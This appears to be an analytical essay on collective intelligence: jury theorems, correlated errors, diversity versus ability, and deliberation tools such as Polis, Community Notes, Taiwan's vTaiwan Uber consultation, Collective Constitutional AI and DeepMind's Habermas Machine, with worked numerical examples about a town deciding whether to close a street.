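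If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each voter alone. In a larger group, the share of correct answers settles near 60%, as the share of heads does with a biased coin, so it rarely falls below half. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

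If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the effect reverses. A majority vote among 11 people is right only 25% of the time, and among 101 only 2%, so the council would do better to ask one resident at random. The theorem assumes that voters are competent, so it can't be used to prove that they are. It therefore can't justify Rousseau's claim about the mistaken minority, even if the general will is a fact that voters can get right.

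Adding voters can also make a group less accurate if their abilities differ. If an engineer who is right 90% of the time forms a committee with two residents who are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 79% of the time. It would take about 41 such residents, voting independently, to match the engineer.

### Shared errors

A secret ballot stops residents from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake if they have read the same report or learned to think about traffic in the same terms.

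Suppose every resident relies on one traffic forecast. In 80% of cases the forecast is sound, and each resident is then right with probability 0.7. In the other 20% it is misleading, and the probability falls to 0.2. Each resident is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a large majority is much less reliable than before:

| Number of voters | Right 60% of the time, independent errors | Right 40% of the time, independent errors | Right 60% of the time, one shared forecast |
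|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

Adding more voters cannot raise the last figure above 80%, because the majority is almost always wrong when the forecast is misleading. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013. As a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the correct answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

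Considering sound and misleading forecasts separately does not save Condorcet's conclusion. The residents' errors become independent again within each case, but the residents are no longer competent when the forecast is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, and regards the idea that huge groups are infallible as untenable.

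Real forecasters share errors too. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses data in which three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.15%. Some questions are hard for everyone, but after allowing for difficulty and ability, forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were still wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Having the same training made no difference. This suggests that a common source of information is more likely than a common method to produce shared errors, but it does not prove that seeing the forecasts caused them, because people may not have joined teams at random.

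### Diversity against ability

People can also solve a problem by improving on each other's attempts. The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulation arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gives each a random score. Each problem solver has a list of three step lengths. It checks the solutions at those distances ahead, moves when it finds a higher score, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and they take turns until none of them can find an improvement.

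*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the simulation with scores from 1 to 100. Nine solvers drawn at random averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine that did best alone, and the random group scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers tended to get stuck in the same places because they were alike. On one circle, all nine used the step lengths 4 and 12.

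Hong and Page added a theorem, which Page later summed up as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how it works with an example. Suppose there are four traffic plans, from A (the worst) to D (the best). One planner can improve A to B and C to D, a second can only improve B to C, and a third can only improve A to B. The first is the best planner on average but gets stuck at B, as would ten copies of that planner. The three different planners together always reach D.

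The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because it also requires that no two solutions have the same value. With that condition added, she considers it trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together succeed, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that copies of a solver add nothing. The theorem then compares a group containing every type of solver with a group of copies of a single solver.

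Thompson illustrates this with six types of solver. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, but the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be clones of a single solver. Employers don't choose staff this way, and even identical workers can divide a task, as ten people painting a house would by taking different walls. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses her mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but her point about clones seems to rule out using the theorem as advice about hiring or voting.

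The simulation is better evidence, since it does not use clones. Thompson argued that it showed the benefits of randomness, because groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random groups. Grim and colleagues replied that this measure of diversity was poor, because it counts two solvers as completely different if they use the same three steps in a different order. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones.

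However, their own extension of the model limits the result. On a circle of random scores, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When neighbouring solutions have similar scores, skill carries over between problems, and groups of the best performers usually win unless the pool of available methods is large. Traffic planning is probably closer to this case, because closing a street at 8:00 has much the same effect as closing it at 8:15. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when.

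Romaniega also points out that all the solvers in the theorem share one scale of value. The town's residents don't share one, so if they took turns changing the plan to the option they liked best, the plan would keep switching between opening and closing the street.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiation. A second study used 152 groups of two to five people.

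Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) or that of the most intelligent member (0.19). The factor also predicted performance on a further task, which was checkers against a computer in the first study (a correlation of 0.52) and architectural design in the second (0.28). Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns to speak and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because the women were better at reading emotions.

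The later evidence is mixed. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes an analysis in which the original team and its collaborators combined 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups. They again found a single factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. But they left out studies by other researchers, most of which conflict with that finding. Bates and Gupta, for example, found that members' average intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Another review found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks involving conflict, planning or creativity, which are closer to what a council does.

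In an earlier review, *g versus c*, Rowe and co-authors judged the available studies sparse and too small, and advised organisations not to rely on the factor yet. In their 2024 experiment with 85 students, two factors fitted the data better than one, but 29 groups are too few to settle the matter. Some small groups may still plausibly work better together than others across a range of tasks, but it is not known whether this reflects a single ability separate from those of the members. None of these studies concerns people who, like the town's voters, answer separately and never meet.

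### The epistemic case for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used results like these in 2013 to argue that democracy tends to make better decisions than rule by a few. She argued that groups that think in varied ways solve problems better than uniform groups of able people. Because nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a new problem will require, including everyone is the safest way to get enough variety. Majority voting can then choose well among the options that discussion produces, for reasons like Condorcet's.

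Romaniega replies that the Hong–Page theorem cannot support this, because its assumptions do not hold in politics, and that applying it properly would favour rule by the competent. The philosopher David Estlund argues against such rule on the grounds that, even if some citizens judge better than others, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest. This is a good reason to include everyone, but it concerns fairness and does not show that a larger group is more accurate.

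Landemore's argument also depends on political questions having correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Russell Muirhead objected to Landemore in 2014 that many political decisions have no such answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the theorems don't require moral truths independent of human beings. The standard can be one a society has constructed, provided it exists before the vote. The entry suggests that the real difficulty is often an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, for example, voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

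This reply works when a town has already adopted a standard, such as a legal limit on pollution, because residents can then be right or wrong about which plan will meet it. But residents who agree on every effect of closing a street can still disagree about whether to close it. Landemore's case is therefore strongest for the factual questions within a political decision and much weaker for the final choice between competing goods.

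### What language models change

A language model can tell residents things that nobody in the town knows, such as what happened when other towns closed their main streets. It can also share what individual residents know, which a vote would not record. If one nurse writes that ambulances use the street every evening, a vote counts her only as one opponent of the closure, but a model that reads all 100 comments can tell the other 99 residents about the ambulances.

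In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt expected an advanced AI to draw knowledge from what they call the Global Brain, the combined information system of people, computers, databases and communication networks. They also suggested using sources such as Wikipedia and social media to gather a consensus on human values and goals. These uses differ because Wikipedia's editors can check a claim about traffic against outside evidence, whereas a consensus on goals shows only what the participants accept.

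Recent experiments show that pooling judgments can help. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy on a classification task by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In the paper's mathematical model, however, a better AI could make people less accurate. If a resident and an AI both relied on the same traffic survey, their agreement adds little evidence. A resident who treats that agreement as independent confirmation counts the survey twice, and a stronger AI gives her more evidence to count twice.

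Models can also improve by exchanging views. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had language models from three families deliberate in small groups on tasks that included estimating quantities in images, reviewing research papers and forecasting sports results. Deliberation reduced error more than averaging independent answers did, but it did not help groups made up of copies of one model. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) found a similar limit when it tested how well human crowds and crowds of copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recognised emotions. GPT-4o started ahead, but only the human crowds improved substantially as they grew. On one of the two tests, human crowds were right 96.0% of the time and GPT-4o crowds 92.4%.

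Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces error variance by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

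The contrast with humans may be exaggerated, because the human figures come from other research and because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Still, the human crowd was far more accurate on the same questions, with a mean squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model.

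It is less clear whether such models make people's own errors more alike. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no further than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters. Residents who all ask the same assistant about pollution would share a source of information, much as the forecasting teams did, and most would be less skilled at correcting it.

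The council can reduce this risk by recording each resident's judgement before showing them an AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. The council should also see how the judgements divide. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side in about 61% of cases. Good advisers therefore often disagree. If advisers share errors, they may all agree on a wrong answer, and the council could not tell this from the votes alone.

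### Findings and wishes

Collective intelligence is the right target when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on what residents want, when residents have some ability to find it, and when their information comes from different sources. If an expert or an air monitor is more reliable, the council should use that instead. The council may also give an engineer's judgement about traffic more weight than a shopkeeper's, which would be unfair in a vote on what the town wants.

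A system that reports "the town has concluded that the street should stay open" is presenting a preference as a finding. Suppose 60 of 100 residents think closing the street would cut pollution and 40 think it would not. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, and each resident is independently right 60% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are more than 3,000 to one. But if 60 residents want the street open, the count shows only that they want it open. Asking more people would give a more precise estimate of the share who want it open, but it would not make the residents who want it closed mistaken.

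Ordinary reward modelling makes the same error when raters disagree about values. Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one underlying truth. This is reasonable when raters judge which answer to a sum is correct, but not when they judge how blunt a chatbot should be.

The opposite mistake is to treat a disagreement about facts as a disagreement about wishes. If residents disagree about whether closing a street would cut pollution, a system might propose closing it on alternate days. A compromise can be fair to people who want different things, but a compromise between a true belief and a false one is no fairer to anyone, and it may hide the fact that a trial closure could settle the question.

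A single ballot usually mixes what people expect with what they want. Ana may vote against a closure because she expects it to fill the side streets with traffic, or because she likes driving through the centre. The system could ask her what she expects to happen, and then what she would want if she were right and if she were wrong. If 30 of the 60 residents who prefer an open street would support a closure once they knew the side streets would stay quiet, the council would learn more from a week's trial than from another vote.

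## Finding shared statements by mapping votes

Polis, an open-source web program from 2012, lets participants write the options they vote on, whereas the council wrote them for the town's ballots. The organisers pose a question, and participants answer it in statements of up to 140 characters. Other participants see those statements one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply, so someone who objects to a statement can only vote against it or write another one.

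*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes two reasons that Colin Megill, a co-founder of the project, has given for leaving out replies. Most people on social media read without writing, so a site that asks mainly for votes can involve more of them. Votes without replies also form a table, which a computer can analyse easily.

### From a table to a map

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

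The program then draws a map using principal component analysis. Each participant starts as a point with one coordinate per statement. The technique finds the direction in which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and uses these two directions as the axes of the map. People who vote alike appear close together. Filling gaps with averages pulls people with few votes towards the centre, so the program moves them back out by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of a ratio, the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. For someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

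Finally, the program sorts the points into opinion groups. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups and difference between them. It never tries a single group, so it divides participants even when their opinions shade gradually from one extreme to the other. Because the whole procedure uses only votes, it works in any language, but it cannot detect that two statements contradict each other.

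### Agreement in every group

Polis scores each statement by multiplying together the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees with it. This score is the statement's group-informed consensus:

C(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s)

Here k is the number of groups, and for each group

P(s) = (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted on s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a few votes from producing an extreme score.

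Suppose Polis divides the town's 100 residents into a group of 80 and a group of 20. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. That is 76% of the town, but multiplying the two shares gives only 0.18. Another statement has the support of 65% of each group, which gives 0.42. A simple count puts the first statement ahead, while group-informed consensus puts the second well ahead. (With the added votes, the scores are 0.20 and 0.41.)

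The formula rests on what Revel and Pénigaud call the bridging hypothesis, that a statement represents a population if people who otherwise differ endorse it. But the formula accounts only for differences that show up as groups on the map. Suppose ten residents who use wheelchairs oppose a plan because it would remove the parking nearest the pharmacy. If eight are in the larger group and two in the smaller, the plan can still have 90% support in each group and score 0.81.

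The score also depends on how many groups the program finds. Support of 65% in each group gives 0.42 with two groups but 0.18 with four, so organisers cannot reuse a pass mark from one consultation in another. Some statement always ranks first, however weak its support. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% and 35% approve. The second is more bridging and also has the higher product of shares (0.105 against 0.08), although about two-thirds of each party do not approve it.

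Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses bridging without first sorting people into groups. Users write notes on posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. The system models user u's rating of note n as

rating = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant m is the same for everyone, and iᵤ reflects how generously the user rates notes. The system uses the ratings to infer fᵤ and fₙ, which place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product fᵤ × fₙ accounts for support from people who share the note's viewpoint. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, reflects the support that the other terms don't explain.

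For example, suppose m is 0.4, every user is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each user holds one of two viewpoints, −1 or +1. A note that averages 0.9 from one side and 0.1 from the other has a helpfulness score of 0.1, while a note that averages 0.7 from both sides scores 0.3. If 80 of 100 raters are on the side that prefers the first note, it has the higher average rating (0.74 against 0.70) but still the lower helpfulness score. Revel and Pénigaud add that the fitting procedure appears to push users towards two poles even when the ratings contain no such division. If so, it shares a weakness with Polis, which always finds at least two groups.

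### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

In 2014 protesters from Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied the parliament. The government later worked with g0v, a network of volunteer programmers, to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new rules with the public. According to *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), the process had to produce a consensus that the government could turn into laws and regulations. In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan's organisers used Polis to discuss UberX, Uber's ride service in private cars.

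On vTaiwan's discussion page, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers asked whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. They told participants to begin each statement with "I feel", to express one feeling at a time and not to answer other people's views. They said the aim was to find the range of groups and the opinions that different sides shared, rather than to count people.

In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng analysed the consultation day by day. They report 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Moderators removed roughly half the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The program found four opinion groups on the first official day, three on the second and two on the third.

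Audrey Tang, who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, described the discussion in a 2016 Polis blog post, "Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition". Nishio gives excerpts in machine translation. In the first few days, the group opposed to Uber, 45% of participants, united behind a demand that Taipei cancel the company's registration (75% agreement). The other group's typical statement was that they preferred Uber to a taxi when not in a hurry (77%).

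A week later, the opponents' leading statement was only that the transport ministry had a duty to act against unlicensed vehicles (87%). The supporters now praised UberX for overturning an unwritten rule that taxi drivers must join a fleet to survive (93%), and their group had grown from 54% to 56% of participants. Eventually, 95% of participants across the groups agreed that the government should use the occasion to make the taxi industry improve, so that drivers and riders would get the same quality of service as with Uber. According to Tang, this happened because Polis displayed the statements with the highest approval, so participants tried to write ones with wider appeal.

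The daily records suggest that the opponents may not have softened their demand. Their milder statement closely matches one that a moderator entered on 30 June, more than two weeks before the first proposal to cancel Uber's licence. A moderate statement that was there from the start may later have become the one that best represented the group.

Other evidence suggests a shift. Tang recalls that a statement refusing to argue with criminals began with 70% agreement and steadily lost support. Moats and Tseng describe a similar statement, that the government should suspend Uber and citizens need not give their opinions. Opponents of Uber favoured it on the second day, but by the end it had more disagree votes than any other statement. However, people joined throughout the month, so changes in the totals do not show that individuals changed their minds. Tang says some taxi drivers moved to the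 pro-Uber group after reading its new statement. This is plausible, but new arrivals alone could have produced a rise of two percentage points.

The map also simplified the discussion a great deal, leaving out more than two-thirds of the variation in votes. According to Small and colleagues, its first axis, which roughly separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22% of the variation, and the second captured 6.2%. Moats and Tseng point out that the participants formed one spectrum with two poles, and that many people whom the program classed as "anti-Uber" liked its low prices and flexible work.

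### What the government did

On 27 August 2015 the organisers held a public meeting and streamed it online. In a written exchange with Rashbrooke, in *Questions about Uber*, Tang confirmed that the agenda included only recommendations with at least 80% agreement on Polis. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* lists the parties' concessions. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister. Taipei's largest taxi company promised better service in return for prices that could vary with demand. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms.

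In May 2016 the government promised to ratify the points of consensus, two of which Tang describes. Participants agreed that cars booked through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but that only yellow taxis may pick people up off the street. They also agreed that the government should encourage or fund similar platforms run by cooperatives in areas with few taxis, but not on whether to use subsidies or tax incentives.

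The conflict with Uber continued. In December 2016, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service in February 2017. According to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), Uber accused the government of protecting an old industry, and the government accused Uber of refusing to admit what kind of business it was in.

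Toh (2017) reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* that Uber returned that April, this time working with rental-car companies. In 2019 the ministry proposed new rules for those companies too, and Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the consultation excluded drivers, consumers and platforms. The Taipei Times (2019) said in an editorial that the change put business interests ahead of those of consumers.

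In Tang's later account, Uber is a registered taxi fleet that never charges less than the meter, while other taxis can be any colour and charge more when demand is high. This resembles what participants approved in 2015. But it also took heavy fines, a suspension and a further change of rules, so the consultation was not solely responsible for the outcome.

### Was it a blended volition?

In a coherent blended volition, each party must agree that the blend keeps enough of its own view. Tang evidently considered vTaiwan an example and added a link about it to LessWrong's entry on the idea.

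The 80% threshold protected both opinion groups. Tang explained to Rashbrooke that, with two groups, a recommendation should have the support of all of the larger group and half of the smaller one. With groups of 55% and 45%, this comes to 77.5% of participants. If 80% of participants agree, at least 25 of every 45 people in the smaller group must agree, even if the larger group is unanimous. The same threshold would not protect a group of 10%, because the other 90% could reach it alone.

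But the participants approved the seven recommendations on the agenda one at a time, and up to 20% of voters may have rejected each. The threshold therefore allows for the unlikely case in which different people rejected different recommendations and nobody accepted all seven. Popular statements also may not fit together. Connor reports that Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, stopped using Polis after one trial because he saw no substantive connection between the statements it had identified as a consensus.

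The August meeting came closer to a blend, since the parties discussed a package and made concessions. Their agreement was narrow and did not last. Tang later said that UberX had not yet met the terms on tax, registration and insurance. The organisers had also left out taxi associations in other cities, mostly because UberX had not expanded there yet, and Tang told Rashbrooke that this was partly why taxi drivers were still protesting. The consultation met a mild version of the condition for the parties in the room, but it did not produce the blended volition of everyone the rules would affect.

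### Principles for a language model

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, used Polis to choose rules for a language model. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise its own answers and choose between them. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that researchers have drawn on legal documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for these principles.

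The new project, Collective Constitutional AI, asked roughly 1,000 American adults which rules an AI should follow. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Polis again found two groups. The researchers kept statements that had high agreement in both groups, merged those that repeated one another, and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers.

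About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

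This procedure is not quite majority rule, because a majority of the whole sample could not carry a statement that one of the two groups rejected. But it shares a weakness with majority rule: a minority spread across both groups, like the wheelchair users in the town, could lose every vote without having much effect on the scores.

The procedure also discards what people disagree about most. The two groups were divided over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution included neither position. A model still has to answer questions in which the common good and liberty conflict, and its answers then depend on the rest of its training, which the developer controls.

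### Bowling Green and AI summaries

In 2018 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve their area. The developers of Polis later used the data to test whether Claude could do some of the work of running such a consultation. According to Connor, they had Claude sort the statements into topics, then summarise each topic and say how far participants agreed. They worried that the summaries might be wrong, so they also tried having Claude write new statements for participants to vote on.

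Bowling Green held a much larger consultation in 2025, called What Could Bowling Green Be?, which combined Polis with language-model tools from Google's Jigsaw unit. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 statements. That averages roughly 130 votes each, so a typical participant saw only about 3% of the statements. Work has since begun on similar consultations across all 435 US congressional districts.

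When there are thousands of statements, officials need a summary, and a model can produce one quickly. But the summary contains sentences that nobody voted on. If some residents ask for street lighting, others for speed cameras and others for more police, the model might summarise this as "residents want safer streets", even if most people who want lighting oppose the cameras. Organisers can reduce this risk by showing the statements behind each claim and how each group voted on them.

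Connor goes further and argues that language models will produce "illusions of consensus", generic statements that only look like agreement. Connor's evidence comes mainly from what the developers have said and published, rather than from comparing their summaries with the results of a face-to-face discussion. It gives good reason to suspect such summaries, but it does not show how often they are misleading.

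### Participants, seed statements and bland agreement

The organisers of the Uber consultation recruited participants by inviting taxi and Uber drivers and by posting and advertising on Facebook. Small and colleagues say the organisers stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as a typical opinion poll. But a large sample can still be unrepresentative, as the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 showed. The Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that vTaiwan's demanding process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology, and that the government can refuse to discuss a topic there.

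Group-informed consensus partly solves this problem. If advertisements attract twice as many Uber supporters as opponents, a statement's score stays much the same, provided that the people in each group are typical of their side. A threshold of 80% of all participants does not correct for this imbalance. Neither method accounts for people who did not take part, such as the taxi drivers in other cities.

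Organisers also influence the result through the statements they enter before anyone else arrives. In the first ten statements, which Moats and Tseng reproduce, the moderator had already proposed that Uber's drivers should have insurance, that its cars should carry clear markings and that the company should pay tax locally. Tang later gave three closely matching terms as the consensus: tax, a prominent display of registration, and insurance. Small and colleagues present the agreement on liability insurance as something that emerged from the discussion.

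The agreement may still be real, since participants were free to vote against the moderator's statements. The three issues may also have been obvious ones to raise. But early statements have more time to collect votes, and participants cannot approve an idea that nobody enters. Organisers could publish their own statements separately and report whether any of the main results came from participants alone. In Taiwan, the statement with 95% agreement came from a participant, whom Tang's post names as Irvin Chen.

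The wording of the question matters too. Small and colleagues advise against narrow yes-or-no questions, but the organisers of the Uber consultation asked one. Moats and Tseng suggest that the question made two opposing camps more likely from the start.

Bridging tends to favour bland statements. In Taiwan, both sides agreed that safety was a top priority but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer. In the town, "children should be safe on their way to school" would probably score higher than "close the street from 8:00 to 8:45 on school days", although only the second specifies what the council should do. Newer versions of Polis may strengthen this tendency, because they show popular statements more often. Other things being equal, a statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear next as one with 40%. The program partly offsets this by favouring new statements and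 those that help place people on the map.

The Uber consultation also shows that a bridging statement can have real content. Compulsory insurance, for example, costs money, and a company could fail to provide it. Wording can matter as much as substance. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Organisers can check whether a statement is too bland by asking what it rules out. A council learns very little from a statement that is compatible with both closing a street and keeping it open.

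They can also publish the disagreements next to the shared statements. Polis already identifies the statements that set each group apart by comparing how likely members and non-members are to agree with them. In the town, members of the larger group are about four times as likely as other residents to support the statement with 76% overall support. The council could report that statement as the larger group's view, and the statement with 65% support in both groups as the view they share.

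## AI-drafted statements on behalf of a group

Polis can rank only the statements that people type in. A language model that has read residents' comments about children and the pharmacy can suggest closing the road during the school run and predict who would agree. Researchers have built two kinds of system that work this way. The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that the whole group will endorse, while generative social choice produces a slate of statements in which each large part of the group should find its own view.

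### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's machine takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of democratic deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group, usually of five people, uses it:

1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
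2. A language model reads the opinions and writes a number of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and a real count picks the winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The models use the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which the members rank again.
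7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The second model is a reward model that keeps each member's preferences separate until the simulated election's votes are counted, whereas ordinary reward modelling pools everyone's ratings into one score. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later credited this election with most of the machine's success in writing statements that groups endorse, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

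The machine can use the Schulze method to count rankings. This method compares every pair of candidates and, if three of them form a cycle, disregards the narrowest majority. If the town's only candidates were a closure, a toll and an open street, the narrowest majority would be the 60 to 40 for an open street over a closure, so the closure would win. Near-copies don't affect the result, so adding an open street with new signs, which changed the winner of the Borda count, would leave the closure in first place.

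The machine's main advantage is that it can add options. Suppose it proposes the school-run closure with reserved parking by the pharmacy, and 70 residents prefer this plan to each of the other three options. The plan then wins despite the cycle among the others. But the count can favour bland statements, as bridging does, because members rank statements by how much they agree with them.

Errors in the predicted rankings matter too, because members vote only on the candidates that advance from the simulated election. If the model mispredicts a member's ranking, that election counts preferences the member doesn't hold. The 2026 assessment warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

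### The experiments in the United Kingdom

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

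A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements. The panel saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result shows that the machine writes slightly better than a motivated amateur. The study didn't compare it with a professional mediator, who would also talk to the people involved.

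Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may value a text more after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the revised statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

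Group members also came to agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side grew from 22.8% to 38.6%.

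Agreement did not rise among 372 people who rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. The summary of the 2024 paper describes them as having directly exchanged views, but they read and rated one another's paragraphs without discussing them. The comparison therefore suggests that a good statement of common ground changes more minds than a set of separate opinions does, but it does not show whether the machine would do better than a conversation. Opinions converged in a similar way when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically.

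### What happened to minority views

To test whether the machine favoured majorities, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They placed every opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. If the majority's opinions sit at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, a statement that weighs everyone equally should sit at 0.71. The first statements averaged 0.71 and the revised ones 0.64, which gave the minority a weight of 0.36 after revision, probably because a first draft close to the majority view attracts more criticism from the minority.

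This measure is rough, since the positions of people's opinions on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with their own ratings of the proposal. It also captures which way a statement leans but not which reasons it contains. If the nurse's point about evening ambulances were dropped from a draft about the street, the draft's position on the line might not change.

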